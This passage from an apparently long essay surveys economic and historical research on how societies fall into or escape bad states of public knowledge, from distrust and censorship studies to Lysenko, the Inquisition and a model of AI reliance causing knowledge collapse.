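| No private business at all | 0 |
| Everyone uncivic, officials sell permits | −0.63 |
| Everyone uncivic, no permits | −1.50 |

In the model, an uncivic society is better off with corrupt officials than with none, because the bribes they demand keep the less productive half of the harmful businesses from opening. Banning private business would be better still. This may explain why people in countries with bad governments often want more government. Anyone who stayed civic in an uncivic society would get a payoff of −1, less than his uncivic neighbours.

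People judge one another correctly in both equilibria, so the distrustful society has no mistake for better information to correct. A campaign to convince its people that their neighbours were honest would deceive them. Cynicism about the press may be justified in the same way. If readers assume that every journalist takes bribes, an honest one gives up the bribes without gaining any readers.

The evidence for the model is suggestive. In a comparison of up to 57 countries, the more distrustful ones regulated business more heavily, and distrust accounted for about a third of the variation in the number of steps needed to open a firm. About 92 per cent of Russians wanted the state to control wages, compared with fewer than half of people in English-speaking and Nordic countries. But the correlation between distrust and regulation does not hold when only poor countries are compared. Aghion and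 colleagues also acknowledge that cause and effect are hard to separate, because European colonists, for example, may have brought both their laws and their attitudes with them.

In the model, deregulating a distrustful society's economy at first reduces trust further. Suppose half the population is civic, seven in ten children take after their parents, and the rest choose for themselves. With the harm assumed above, the children who choose all become uncivic, so the civic share falls to 35 per cent in one generation and about 25 per cent in the next. Aghion and colleagues report that surveys in former socialist countries fit this prediction, but so much else changed there at the same time that the surveys can't show deregulation was the cause.

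### Refusing to hear bad news

People can also keep the truth from themselves. *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) models a group whose members work on a joint project and all receive the same bad news about it. Each can accept the news and stop work, or explain it away and carry on. Those who carry on waste effort but feel less dread in the meantime, because their present happiness depends partly on what they expect to happen.

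Denial spreads when the people in denial harm those around them. If a bank's traders keep buying bad mortgages, each trader's prospects get worse with every colleague who ignores the warnings. The truth becomes harder to face, so more traders avoid it. But denial limits itself when it helps others, as in a football team that is probably going to lose. Each player's prospects improve if the rest stay optimistic and keep trying, which makes the bad news easier to accept.

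Let *q* be the probability of good news, θ*H* the value of the project after good news and θ*L* its value after bad news, and let 1 − α be the share of each person's payoff that depends on what the others do. Bénabou shows that the group can settle into either shared realism or shared denial if

(1 − *q*)(θ*H* − θ*L*) < (1 − α)(−θ*L*),

provided that people's hopes matter to them neither too little nor too much. The right-hand side is the harm that other people's delusions do to each member, and the left-hand side reflects the temptation to deny bad news that each would feel in any case. Suppose good news has a probability of 80 per cent, and the project is worth 1 after good news and −2 after bad. The left-hand side is then 0.6 and the right-hand side is 2(1 − α), so the condition holds if more than 30 per cent of each person's payoff depends on the others.

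Groups whose members share the same fate and can't easily leave are therefore especially at risk. Leaving a country is usually harder than leaving a firm, and Bénabou suggests that the argument extends to matters one person can do little to change, such as the state of the economy and global warming. But being able to leave may not be enough. Employees of the energy company Enron held on average 58 per cent of their pension savings in its shares, and most never sold them, although they could have at almost any time before the company collapsed.

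There is good experimental evidence that individuals resist bad news. David Eil and Justin Rao, whom Bénabou cites, found that people who learned how they ranked in intelligence or looks adjusted their opinions of themselves less after bad news than after good. For the spread of denial through organisations, Bénabou had to rely mainly on case studies and official inquiries, where it can be hard to tell an employee who was afraid to speak from one who had deceived himself. How insiders spent their own money is better evidence of what they believed. Managers who packaged mortgages for sale were more likely than property lawyers to buy a house at the peak of the American housing bubble, which suggests that many of them believed what they told their customers.

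Once bad news arrives, everyone in such a group may want to silence the messenger. The same people might have agreed in advance to protect messengers, because they knew they would be tempted to silence them. Bénabou uses this to explain why societies write free speech into constitutions and pass laws to protect whistleblowers before they need them.

### Loyalty instead of accuracy

People who feel threatened look for allies, and they can show their loyalty by repeating what their group says, especially if outsiders find it absurd. They also have less reason to care about accuracy if they can't tell what is true. Someone who reads ten conflicting accounts of a massacre, several of them forged, may reasonably decide that he will never find out what happened, and accept his own side's version. A politician can encourage this by exaggerating the threat and by spreading so many contradictory stories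 that people stop trying to work out which are true. As more people give up, those who still check the facts have fewer listeners, and some of them will give up too.

This account is plausible, but it is not clear how often people respond to danger or confusion this way. Danger can also make accurate news more valuable, for example to someone who needs to know which road out of a city is open. Confused people might turn to a better source, if they have one and think it worth the trouble.

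### Students who did not want uncensored news

An experiment in Beijing tested whether people use a better source when they have one. China's internet censorship system, the Great Firewall, blocks many foreign news websites, but software that gets around it costs at most $25 a month and is sometimes free. Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, recruited 1,807 undergraduates at two universities, of whom 331 already used such software. Of the remaining students, they gave a random two thirds free use of a fast, reliable tool for 18 months.

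About two thirds of the students with free access also received four months of encouragement to read foreign news. For the first two months, they got newsletters that described foreign news websites and explained that these sites reported sensitive events differently. They then got four quizzes, each of which paid $2.50 for an answer they could find within minutes on the front page of the *New York Times*'s Chinese edition.

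Access alone barely changed what students read. Only 55 per cent activated the tool, while 86 per cent of students who won a subscription to a Chinese video service at the same time activated their subscription. Regular users of the tool spent more than an hour a day on foreign websites, but fewer than 5 per cent of them regularly read foreign news.

The newsletters had little effect on reading either, but the quizzes increased it, and students kept reading the *New York Times* for the remaining year of the experiment. The lasting increase averaged 3.4 minutes a week across all the encouraged students with access, including those who never activated the tool. This is about a quarter of the time the newspaper's American subscribers spent on its website. The students read much more when there was censored news to read. In the week when newspapers published the Panama Papers, a leak about the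 offshore wealth of politicians and their families, reading time was more than double its average.

When free access ended, 23 per cent of the encouraged students paid to renew it, or 52 per cent including those who said they would buy a different tool. About a fifth of the students who had received access without encouragement also intended to keep it, though they had used it mostly for services like Google and YouTube rather than for news.

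Fear doesn't seem to explain the initial lack of interest, since a prize of $2.50 is unlikely to overcome fear of the police. The students weren't hiding their opinions from the researchers either. About 69 per cent said they did not completely trust the central government, and the share was almost the same when the survey method concealed individual answers.

Chen and Yang think the students underestimated how much they would learn from foreign news. A student who believes it adds nothing never reads it, so she never discovers that she is wrong, like the doctors in the earlier example who gave up the better treatment. The experiment can't rule out that the quizzes simply created a habit, but students who took them also came to trust foreign newspapers more and to believe Chinese ones were more heavily censored than they had thought. Students ignored the newsletters and changed their minds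 only after reading the news themselves. These results suggest that it is not enough to do what David Yang recommended to the American Economic Association: "We need to tell people where to look."

Their political views changed considerably. Their trust in the central government was about a fifth lower than that of students who had not read foreign news, and the share planning to apply to graduate schools abroad was 13.5 percentage points higher, although they were no more likely to protest. They also knew more about events that the Chinese media had not reported. But not all their beliefs became more accurate. Their forecasts of the Chinese stock market were slightly too pessimistic, and their forecasts of American economic growth were less accurate than those of other students.

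### How cheaply could weak demand be overcome?

This kind of ignorance doesn't need the social pressure that sustains preference falsification, since each student could escape it alone by reading a few articles. Students who read the news also passed it on too rarely to keep it spreading. A student who knew about a censored event told any given roommate without access only about 12 per cent of the time. With three roommates, each student who knows informs about 0.35 others, so the news dies out unless more students find it themselves. Doubling the number of people each student talks to would raise that figure only to 0.7, and the news would still die out. Students probably also talk to people other than their roommates, which the experiment did not measure, but they may be reluctant to raise sensitive subjects with people they know less well.

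Having a roommate who looks for censored news appears both to encourage a student to look for it and to reduce the need to. Before the experiment, three quarters of the students who used software to get around censorship had a roommate who used it too, compared with about a quarter of those who did not. The universities assigned the rooms, so users probably did not simply choose to live together. But students without their own access learned about twice as much from an informed roommate as students who had it, which gave them less reason to get access themselves.

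Chen and Yang used a quiz question about the Panama Papers to estimate the effect of giving every student free access to the uncensored internet. The share who could answer it would rise by only 3 percentage points without encouragement, and by another 30, to 98 per cent, with encouragement. It would then stay above 90 per cent after students had to pay for access themselves. In the published version, Chen and Yang (2019) therefore conclude that China's censorship could survive even if many people gained access to the uncensored internet.

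The more hopeful estimate is less secure because it assumes that 72 per cent of the newly exposed students would pay to keep their access, well above the 23 per cent who renewed in the experiment. The Panama Papers were also unusually famous, and more than half of the untreated students with no treated roommates could already answer the question. Most Chinese people do not attend leading universities, and they might respond more weakly than these students, or more strongly because they know less to begin with.

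Still, the quiz prizes came to at most $10 a student, and their effect lasted more than a year. If weak demand keeps a population ignorant, a small, temporary push may achieve more than permanent free access. A government that noticed such a push on a national scale would probably try to stop it, and the Great Firewall already makes one difficult to organise. The few readers determined to find the *New York Times* can get through, but the firewall makes it very expensive for the newspaper to recruit the many who have never thought of reading it.

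## How long have good and bad states of public knowledge lasted in history, and what ended them?

China has censored the internet for less than thirty years, which is too short to show how long such a policy can keep people ignorant. Older cases give a better idea, and they also show what happened after a censor or patron was gone.

### Scholars who could leave

From about 1500 until the late eighteenth century, European scholars exchanged letters, books and specimens across borders, often with people they had never met. They called their community the Republic of Letters. In *A Culture of Growth* (2016), the economic historian Joel Mokyr argues that this community made the Scientific Revolution possible and so helped lead to the Industrial Revolution.

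According to Mokyr, scholars in the Republic of Letters competed mainly for reputation. A prince who wanted a court mathematician couldn't judge the candidates himself, so he hired one whom other mathematicians admired. This gave scholars a reason to publish discoveries they might otherwise have kept secret and to look for one another's mistakes.

Europe's political divisions protected scholars. The Roman Inquisition condemned Galileo in 1633 and banned his books, but a printer in Leiden published his great work on mechanics five years later. When France outlawed Protestantism in 1685, Protestant scholars and printers fled to Dutch cities, where they produced journals that were read all over Europe. Rulers who persecuted scholars often lost them to rival states. Mokyr doesn't think division alone would have been enough, since a scholar in a small state would have had few readers at home.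 Printing, the post and Latin gave him readers across the continent.

Mokyr contrasts Europe with China, where one government set one examination for almost anyone who wanted high office. From 1313 until 1905, with some interruptions, candidates had to know the Confucian classics as the philosopher Zhu Xi had interpreted them. The government abolished the examination only after a series of defeats by foreign armies. Chinese scholars still found errors under this official orthodoxy. In the seventeenth century, for example, Yan Ruoqu showed that several chapters of one of the classics were forgeries.

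Mokyr's evidence is mostly biographies, letters and comparisons between regions, and there was only one Republic of Letters. Its members' competition for reputation fits the theory of strategic complements well, and the community recovered from disturbances such as the French persecution. But books were getting cheaper and cities richer throughout the period, so nobody can tell how well it would have lasted without these changes. The community never collapsed, but by about 1800 specialist journals, national academies and universities had taken over most of its work.

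### A flourishing that faded

Science in the medieval Islamic world flourished for about as long and then declined. Chaney (2023), in *Religion and the Rise and Fall of Islamic Science*, measured the decline with data on 31,888 authors who died between 800 and 1500. He estimates that these are about 40 per cent of all the authors who worked there. Their names come from modern library catalogues and from historical biographical dictionaries, some of which Muslim scholars compiled before the decline.

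| Authors who died in the | Scientists | Secular officials | Attached to a madrasa | With a title of religious authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800s | 3.5% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 1.1% |
| 900s | 4.0% | 5.2% | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| 1000s | 3.0% | 8.2% | 0.3% | 1.4% |
| 1100s | 2.7% | 6.0% | 1.6% | 8.5% |
| 1200s | 3.0% | 3.3% | 2.9% | 33.3% |
| 1300s | 2.0% | 1.6% | 7.8% | 42.8% |
| 1400s | 1.4% | 0.9% | 7.2% | 46.1% |

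These shares imply about 210 scientists who died in the 900s and only 40 who died in the 1400s.

Chaney thinks the main reason was a change in who held power and paid for learning. After 750, a growing civil service sponsored translations of Greek science. Its officials used mathematics in their work, and knowing science helped them win appointments. They also valued reasoned argument because it weakened religious leaders who claimed a special right to interpret Islam. From the eleventh century, the civil service lost power to religious scholars, who gained salaried posts, many of them in madrasas (colleges of Islamic law). Studying law then offered ambitious young men better career prospects than studying astronomy.

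The timing counts against some other explanations. In the eastern Islamic world, the decline began more than a century before the Mongols invaded. In the west, Christian armies were a serious threat after 1100, but the share of scientists did not clearly fall until the 1400s, after the first madrasa had opened in Islamic Spain. Chaney compared 80 cities and found no clear decline before a city's first madrasa. Non-Muslims made up fewer than 1 per cent of authors even before the decline, so their disappearance can't explain much of the decline.

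The figures don't show whether religious leaders drove science out or whether it lost its funders, because both changes happened at the same time. The decline was also slow: the share of scientists was about the same in the 1200s as in the 1000s, and about 60 per cent of the fall came later.

Some historians deny that Islamic science declined in the medieval period. Chaney names George Saliba and Sonja Brentjes, and *Re-Evaluating the Development of the Islamic Sciences* (Lucas 2024) also argues against what its subtitle calls the "Myth of Decline". They can point to Ibn al-Shatir, a timekeeper at the great mosque of Damascus in the fourteenth century, whose model of the moon's motion closely matches the one Copernicus later used. In Chaney's data, the share of scientists who were also religious authorities rose from 7 per cent before 1100 to about 60 per cent in the 1400s. He takes this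 as a sign that science increasingly had to serve religious purposes, but it could also mean that mosques and colleges had become patrons of science. His figures are good evidence that science became a smaller part of intellectual life, but weaker evidence about its quality.

If Chaney is right, a good epistemic state can last for centuries and then fade without a foreign conquest or an economic collapse. In an earlier chapter, *Islam and human capital formation*, Chaney suggests that religious diversity and tolerance had restrained conservative leaders for hundreds of years. He also cites a survey that found 46 mainly Muslim countries produced only 1.17 per cent of the world's scientific literature between 1997 and 2007. This low share doesn't show that the medieval decline left these countries stuck, since colonial rule, poverty and war came in between. Scientific publishing in Iran and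 Turkey has since grown rapidly.

### Soviet biology under Lysenko

The Soviet government destroyed its country's genetics research much faster. Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist, denied that genes exist and claimed that plants could inherit traits their parents had acquired from the environment. In the 1930s, after the state's seizure of farms caused a famine, he promised to improve harvests quickly, while geneticists said that breeding better crops would take years. He became head of the national academy of agricultural sciences in 1938. The police arrested his most eminent opponent, the plant geneticist Nikolai Vavilov, in 1940, and Vavilov died in prison in 1943.

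In August 1948, Lysenko told the academy that the Communist Party's Central Committee had approved his report. Stalin had edited the report himself. Officials then closed genetics laboratories and rewrote textbooks, and by a common estimate about 3,000 biologists lost their jobs or their freedom. Historians have mostly had to measure the damage by the careers lost, because nobody knows what the missing research would have found.

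Bad harvests did not expose Lysenko, partly because he controlled the evidence. He tested some of his methods by sending questionnaires to collective farms, whose managers had good reason to report success. Stalin's death in 1953 weakened Lysenko, and about 300 scientists signed a letter against him in 1955, but the new leader, Nikita Khrushchev, came to support him too. Lysenko lost his power only after Khrushchev's colleagues forced him out in October 1964. By then, Lysenko's doctrine had been official for 16 years, and he had been influential for about 30.

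Genetics returned to Soviet schools and universities within a few years. Many biologists had never believed Lysenko, and some had continued their research under the protection of nuclear physicists, whom the government did not want to offend because it needed their bombs. Foreign scientists had also carried on with genetics, so their Soviet colleagues could read what they had missed. This looks more like preference falsification than a self-sustaining state of ignorance. The doctrine depended on a ruler's support and collapsed when that support ended, although Soviet biology took much longer to make up for the years and people it had lost.

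### Spain after the Inquisition

The Spanish Inquisition, founded in 1478 to suppress heresy, lasted until 1834. Fear of it would be enough to explain why people kept quiet during those 356 years. *The Long Run Effects of Religious Persecution* (Drelichman, Vidal-Robert and Voth, 2021) examines what remained afterwards by comparing records of 67,521 trials with the condition of Spanish municipalities today.

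Trials began with secret denunciations, and most of the evidence came from the relatives and acquaintances of the accused. More than a quarter of trials were for heretical statements, some of them only spoken. The inquisitors tried only about 380 people a year across Spain, but they announced many of the sentences in large public ceremonies, so a few cases could frighten a whole district. Drelichman and colleagues therefore measured persecution in each municipality as the share of years with surviving records in which the Inquisition tried at least one resident.

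In places with more persecution, people today go to church more, trust others less and have less education. They also appear to be poorer. The researchers estimated incomes from satellite measurements of light at night, and found a median of about €19,450 per person in places with no recorded trials and less than €18,000 where the Inquisition had been active in more than three years out of four. They calculate that Spain's economy would be 4.1 per cent larger if the Inquisition had never existed.

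For most places, the differences are small. In a municipality one standard deviation above another in persecution, which is a typical gap, income per person is about €330 lower. By the study's estimates, the share of people who finished secondary school is about 0.3 percentage points lower. The difference in trust is at most a twentieth of a standard deviation, although the true difference may be larger because the survey data are patchy.

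Drelichman and colleagues think it unlikely that the Inquisition chose places that were already poor, because it funded itself with fines and confiscations and so had a reason to look for heretics where there was money. In Castile, persecution was five times as intense in places that had a hospital, which was a sign of local wealth. Most of these hospitals dated from the early 1500s. Controlling for them reduces the estimated effect of persecution on income by a third. The researchers also found more supporters of Carlism, an ultra-conservative Catholic movement that fought a series of civil wars from 1833 to 1876, in areas with more persecution. The differences between areas therefore seem to have existed soon after the Inquisition closed.

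They do not claim to have proved that the Inquisition caused the differences. If it did, distrust could have outlasted the Inquisition in the way Aghion and colleagues describe, as parents prepared their children to live among distrustful neighbours. But low incomes and poor schools can also pass from one generation to the next. And none of these measures shows directly whether people in persecuted towns are worse at finding out what is true.

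The Inquisition was declining long before it was abolished. By the late eighteenth century, liberal ideas had spread through Spanish politics and society, and the Inquisition's courts held far fewer trials, many of which ended in acquittal.

### Six centuries of antisemitism

During the Black Death of 1348 to 1350, many Germans believed that Jews had caused the plague by poisoning wells. The pope intervened on the Jews' behalf, and the medical faculties of Paris and Montpellier declared the accusation false, but many towns murdered their Jewish inhabitants anyway. In *Persecution Perpetuated* (2012), Voigtländer and Voth asked whether these towns were more antisemitic than others nearly 600 years later.

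They studied 325 towns that had Jewish communities in both periods.

| | No pogrom in 1348–50 | Pogrom in 1348–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Towns with a pogrom in the 1920s | 1.1% | 8.2% |
| Nazi share of the vote in 1928 | 2.7% | 4.0% |
| Letters to the antisemitic newspaper *Der Stürmer*, per 10,000 people | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Towns with attacks on synagogues in 1938 | 79% | 94% |

The first row is the basis for the claim that a medieval pogrom made another one in the 1920s about six times as likely. Pogroms occurred in the 1920s in 19 of the 232 towns that had medieval pogroms, and in only 1 of the 88 that didn't. One more town with an attack in the smaller group would have reduced the ratio to less than four. The other measures are also evidence of persistence, so the case for it doesn't depend on that ratio alone. Even so, 213 of the 232 towns with medieval pogroms had none in the 1920s.

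Most of the towns were small, and before industrialisation few outsiders moved in or married into local families. Church sculptures and passion plays, which often blamed the Jews for the death of Christ, may also have sustained the hatred in towns where no Jews lived. The Bavarian town of Deggendorf celebrated a fourteenth-century massacre every year until 1968.

The link between medieval and modern antisemitism was weaker in towns of the Hanseatic League, a network of northern trading cities, in southern cities open to trade, and in cities that grew rapidly after 1750. Voigtländer and Voth suggest that parents in trading towns had more reason to raise tolerant children, and that newcomers to growing cities brought different beliefs. Contact with outsiders may explain both patterns, but geographical isolation had no direct effect on how strongly antisemitism persisted, so being easy to reach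 apparently did not weaken the link without trade or immigration.

This is evidence that a prejudice can last for centuries. It is weaker evidence about how well a society can find errors, since German universities led the world in several sciences while these prejudices survived in nearby towns.

### Do neighbouring towns count as separate evidence?

The Spanish and German findings both come from comparing places on a map, which can produce convincing results by accident. Suppose 100 villages are spread over four valleys, two wet and two dry. In two of the valleys everybody votes for the left, for reasons that have nothing to do with rain. There is a one in three chance that the left-wing valleys are exactly the two wet ones or the two dry ones. There are only four separate cases here, but someone who treated the villages as 100 would conclude that such a perfect match could hardly be chance.

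The economic historian Morgan Kelly has argued since 2019 that this problem affects much of the research on historical persistence. In *Understanding Persistence*, Kelly reviewed 25 studies from leading journals and found that basic checks for geographical trends typically reduced the estimated effects by more than half.

In *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, Conley and Kelly (2024) use simulations to demonstrate the problem. They scattered 250 imaginary towns over a square and gave each one a "historical" number and a "modern" number. The two sets were unrelated, but nearby towns had similar values, as they do in real data. A standard test that should report a false connection about 5 per cent of the time did so in 38 per cent of the simulations. Researchers usually measure the strength of such a result with a *t*-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error, and treat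 anything above about 2 as significant. The *t*-statistic was above 4 in 8 per cent of the simulations, a level that would normally seem almost impossible by chance.

They then re-examined one leading result from each of 30 published studies. After they adjusted for geographical trends and similarity between neighbours, only two results were still significant at the usual 5 per cent level, and two more at 10 per cent.

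The Spanish and German results both pass a simpler test, in which Conley and Kelly replaced the modern outcome with random patterns that had similar geographical trends and clustering. The Spanish result does especially well, probably because the Inquisition's activity varied greatly between neighbouring places. Passing this test is encouraging but not decisive, because 13 of the 30 results passed it after adjustment for simple trends, and at least nine of those were no longer significant even at 10 per cent under the stricter method.

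Drelichman and colleagues replied to an earlier version of the criticism. They report that the errors in their estimates are mostly not similar in neighbouring places, and that the results for income, religiosity and trust stay significant at 1 per cent after correcting for any remaining similarity. The result for education is weaker. They also cite other economists who think Kelly exaggerated the problem. Their choice of correction matters, though, because Kelly found in *Persistence, Randomization, and Spatial Noise* that different corrections give markedly different answers.

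Voigtländer and Voth had already compared each town that had a medieval pogrom with the two nearest towns that did not, typically about 20 miles away. They still found more antisemitism in the pogrom towns on all six of their measures. This comparison removes most differences between regions, such as those between Bavaria and the Rhineland, but it can't rule out unrecorded differences between neighbouring towns.

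Conley and Kelly's argument means that a long list of persistence studies is much weaker evidence than it appears, particularly since journals are more likely to publish a paper that finds a connection across six centuries than one that doesn't. They don't conclude that history has no lasting effects, and an effect may be real even when the data are too poor to measure it.

### The short-lived cases

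People who look to history for examples of lock-in will mostly find states that lasted, because those that ended quickly are easy to forget. Few people now remember N-rays, a supposed form of radiation that the French physicist René Blondlot announced in 1903. Dozens of scientists reported seeing their effects. In 1904 the American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory and secretly removed an essential part of the apparatus in the dark, but Blondlot's team still reported seeing N-rays. Most physicists soon lost interest.

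Even someone who chose cases at random could overestimate how long bad states last. Suppose half of them last five years and half last fifty. A historian who picks a year at random and studies whatever bad state existed then will find a long one ten times out of eleven.

Forethought gives the Scientific Revolution and the Enlightenment as examples of good epistemic states that reinforced themselves, and cults as examples of bad ones. It notes that cults often make members live together and cut off critical friends and relatives, and that Scientology treats psychiatrists' rejection of its claims as proof of a conspiracy. Both practices can keep false beliefs in place, because a member who hears only other members is unlikely to discover a mistake, and one who sees criticism as evidence of a plot can become more certain as she hears more of it.

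But long-lived sects are a poor guide to what usually happens to closed groups, because most people leave such groups or never join, and the groups themselves vary greatly in how long they last. Sociologist Eileen Barker's *The Making of a Moonie* (1984) found that about nine in ten people who attended introductory workshops of the Unification Church, whose members are often called Moonies, in the London area did not join. Most of those who joined left within a few years. Richard Sosis and Eric Bressler's *Cooperation and Commune Longevity* (2003) examined 83 American communes founded mostly in the nineteenth century. Religious communes generally outlasted secular ones, and those that demanded more sacrifices of their members lasted longer still.

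A sect is also much smaller than the society around it, and has to work constantly to keep outside opinion away. A country can more easily stop people from leaving, but has more trouble stopping millions of people from comparing what they hear.

The Enlightenment is better evidence of self-reinforcement, because the Republic of Letters gave its members reasons to maintain good practices and survived serious attacks. Medieval Islamic science probably had similar advantages, since more scholars meant more teachers, books and informed patrons, but these advantages at most slowed its decline.

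### How people escaped

The bad states that ended did so mainly in three ways, including outside competition and visible failure. Outside competition ended the Chinese examination system, after foreign armies showed that an education in the classics did not produce a state that could defend itself. Visible failure also helped end that system, and it helped end belief in N-rays, because anyone could see that the experiment gave the same result without its essential part. Failure did much less to discredit Lysenko, because farm managers hid it and rulers punished people who pointed it out.

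A change of ruler led to Lysenko's removal, and a change of Soviet policy helped bring about the revolutions of 1989. But a new ruler can also prolong a bad state of public knowledge, as Khrushchev did by supporting Lysenko, and a change in who holds power can damage a good one, as it may have done in the medieval Islamic world. Replacing rulers often gives a country more chances both to correct its mistakes and to lose a good state of public knowledge.

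None of these states of public knowledge has proved permanent, although some attitudes apparently survived for generations after the events that may have caused them. North Korea might be an exception. One family has controlled what people there can learn since 1948, although smugglers bring in South Korean films. Nobody knows what North Koreans would believe if the police stopped looking for those films.

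Past escapes are limited evidence about the future, because in almost every case somebody beyond the ruler's reach was still free to find out the truth. Galileo had his printer in Leiden, and Soviet geneticists had foreign colleagues who had never stopped doing genetics. There are hardly any historical examples of a bad state of public knowledge that covered the whole world, so we have little idea from history how long one would last.

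## Can reliance on AI drain the shared knowledge it depends on?

Much of what a society knows is a by-product of people solving their own problems. A programmer who spends an evening on a strange error may post the solution on a public forum, and a doctor puzzled by one patient may publish the case. If an AI assistant can solve such problems in a minute, working through them is no longer worth the trouble, and other people lose what they would have learned from that work.

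Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model this worry mathematically in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*. Under some conditions, their model has two stable states, one rich in shared knowledge and one with none.

### Learning as a by-product

A good decision in the model takes two kinds of knowledge. General knowledge, such as how shares and bonds behave, is useful to everybody. Context-specific knowledge is about one person's situation, such as how much she can afford to lose. The two are complements, meaning each is worth more with the other. A stronger assumption in the model is that context-specific knowledge is worth nothing without general knowledge.

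Each period, a new cohort of people make one guess about the general state of the world and one about their own case. A guess is right if it falls within one unit of the truth. The chance of this depends on the precision of a person's information, which is 1 divided by the variance of her error. At precision *z* the chance is

*P*(*z*) = 2Φ(√*z*) − 1,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It is 68 per cent at a precision of 1 and 95 per cent at a precision of 4. A person who puts in effort *e* gets

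*U* = *k P*(*X*) + (1 − *k*) *P*(*X*) *P*(*Y*) − *e*^α/α.

Here *X* is the precision of the general knowledge her community shares, *Y* is the precision of what she knows about her own case, and *k* is the share of the benefit that general knowledge brings on its own. The last term is the burden of effort. Since α is greater than 1, each extra hour adds more burden than the one before.

Her knowledge of her own case is

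*Y* = *Y*₀ + κ*e* + τ,

where *Y*₀ is what she knows at the start, κ*e* is what she learns through effort, and τ is the precision of the AI's advice. Her effort also reveals a little about the world in general, and the community pools these contributions. If everyone's effort adds up to *E*, next period's stock *X*′ satisfies

1/*X*′ = 1/(*X* + λ*E*) + Σ².

Learning adds λ*E* to the stock of shared knowledge, and Σ² measures how much the world changes between periods. The stock runs down unless people keep learning, because these changes make existing knowledge out of date, as new diseases do to a medical textbook.

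Each person is one of so many that she ignores what her effort adds to the stock and learns only to help with her own case. She benefits less from learning if the AI's advice on her case is already good, or if *X* is low, because *P*(*X*) multiplies the benefit. People therefore learn more when the previous cohort learned more, and less when the AI's advice is good.

### When the stock collapses

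The outcome depends on how strongly people respond to incentives. The elasticity of effort in the model is ε = 1/(α − 1), so a 1 per cent fall in the reward for learning reduces learning by about ε per cent. When the stock *X* is close to zero, the effort needed to replace what goes out of date is proportional to *X*², while the effort people choose is proportional to *X*^(ε/2). If ε is greater than 4, chosen effort shrinks faster than needed effort as *X* falls, so a stock that gets low enough keeps falling towards zero. Acemoglu and colleagues call this state knowledge collapse. An elasticity of 4 is high, since it means people cut their learning by about a third when the reward falls by 10 per cent.

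When the elasticity is above 4 and the AI's precision is below a critical level, the stock of shared knowledge has two stable states with a tipping point between them. A more precise AI raises the tipping point and lowers the good state, until the two meet at the critical level. Beyond that level, the stock collapses from any starting point. When the elasticity is below 4, the stock recovers from any level above zero, but a more precise AI still makes it settle at a lower level.

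Suppose that α = 1.1, which gives an elasticity of 10, and that *k* = 0, *Y*₀ = 1, Σ² = 0.1 and κ = 20, with enough people in the community that λ*E* = 20*e*. These numbers are invented to make collapse possible. Welfare is the chance of being right about both parts minus the cost of effort. Solving the equations for the stocks that reproduce themselves gives the following long-run results.

| AI precision τ | Tipping point | Stock in the good state | Right about the world | Right about own case | Right about both | Cost of effort | Welfare |
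|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002 | 3.77 | 95% | 93% | 88% | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.03 | 3.04 | 92% | 93% | 86% | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| 1.5 | 0.11 | 2.51 | 89% | 93% | 83% | 0.03 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 1.66 | 80% | 93% | 75% | 0.01 | 0.74 |
| Above 2.14 | None | None | – | – | – | – | 0 |

When an AI of precision 2 arrives, people cut their effort by about three quarters, know their own cases slightly better than before, and see their welfare rise from 0.80 to 0.87. The stock of shared knowledge then shrinks from one cohort to the next, and welfare ends at 0.74, lower than it was without AI. In the long run, people are right less often about the world, but they are right about their own cases as often as before, because the AI's advice has almost exactly replaced their own research.

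So welfare can fall as AI becomes more accurate. Extra precision helps little when people already understand their own cases, while each further loss of general knowledge does more harm than the last. Under a mild assumption about how much people know at the start, Acemoglu and colleagues prove that raising precision beyond some level lowers long-run welfare, even when the elasticity is below 4.

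### Pooling knowledge and limiting AI

Better pooling of what people learn always helps in this model. If each contribution reaches more people, the same effort adds more to the stock of knowledge, and a larger stock makes effort more worthwhile. But the protection grows slowly with community size. Doubling the community in the example raises the critical precision only from 2.14 to 2.31, and in very large communities it grows with the logarithm of their size.

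Acemoglu and colleagues also consider having a regulator limit the accuracy of AI advice by adding random noise to it. If the stock of shared knowledge has already fallen too far, the regulator would first withhold the advice altogether. The MIT Stone Center's summary for policymakers, *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), describes this as a temporary moratorium followed by a permanent cap.

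The example shows why a moratorium might be necessary. If people use an AI of precision 3 for about twenty periods, the stock falls to roughly 0.44. Reducing the precision to 2 at that point would not restore the stock, because it is already below the tipping point for that precision, which is 0.45. Withdrawing the AI completely lowers the tipping point to 0.002, and the stock rises back above 3.5 within four periods.

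A cap would be hard to set and harder to enforce. The best precision in the example is about 0.9, well below the critical 2.14. As a community grows, though, the ratio of the best precision to the critical one approaches 1/α, which is at least 80 per cent whenever collapse is possible. A regulator who aimed for the best precision in a large community would therefore be aiming close to the critical level, with parameters that nobody has measured. The noise would also give some patients worse advice today for the benefit of later cohorts. In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026), Kallel and El Louadi add that no developer has a reason to make its own product worse, and that a state that leads in AI has little interest in an international limit.

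### How sharply would people stop learning?

Nobody knows the elasticity of effort, as Kallel and El Louadi emphasise, and it probably varies a great deal. Doctors need to keep their licences and avoid lawsuits, so they are unlikely to stop studying because a chatbot answers well. Someone learning to program only to finish one spreadsheet may stop learning at once. This uncertainty matters most for the claim that societies could get trapped. The weaker claim, that good advice reduces shared knowledge without destroying it, holds in the model at any elasticity.

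People may also use the time they save to learn something else. Kallel and El Louadi point to experiments in which customer-support staff and professional writers worked faster with AI. If a programmer who no longer hunts for missing brackets studies security flaws and publishes what she finds, the community could gain. The model excludes this possibility because any effort people save disappears. But faster work is not evidence that people are learning something else, because an employer may fill the saved time with more of the same work.

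In one extension of the model, contributions to the common stock can fall more slowly than effort does. If contributions are proportional to *e*^β, where *e* is effort, collapse requires an elasticity above 4/β. With β at a half, halving effort reduces contributions by only 29 per cent, and the elasticity must exceed 8 for collapse to occur.

### Stack Overflow and Wikipedia

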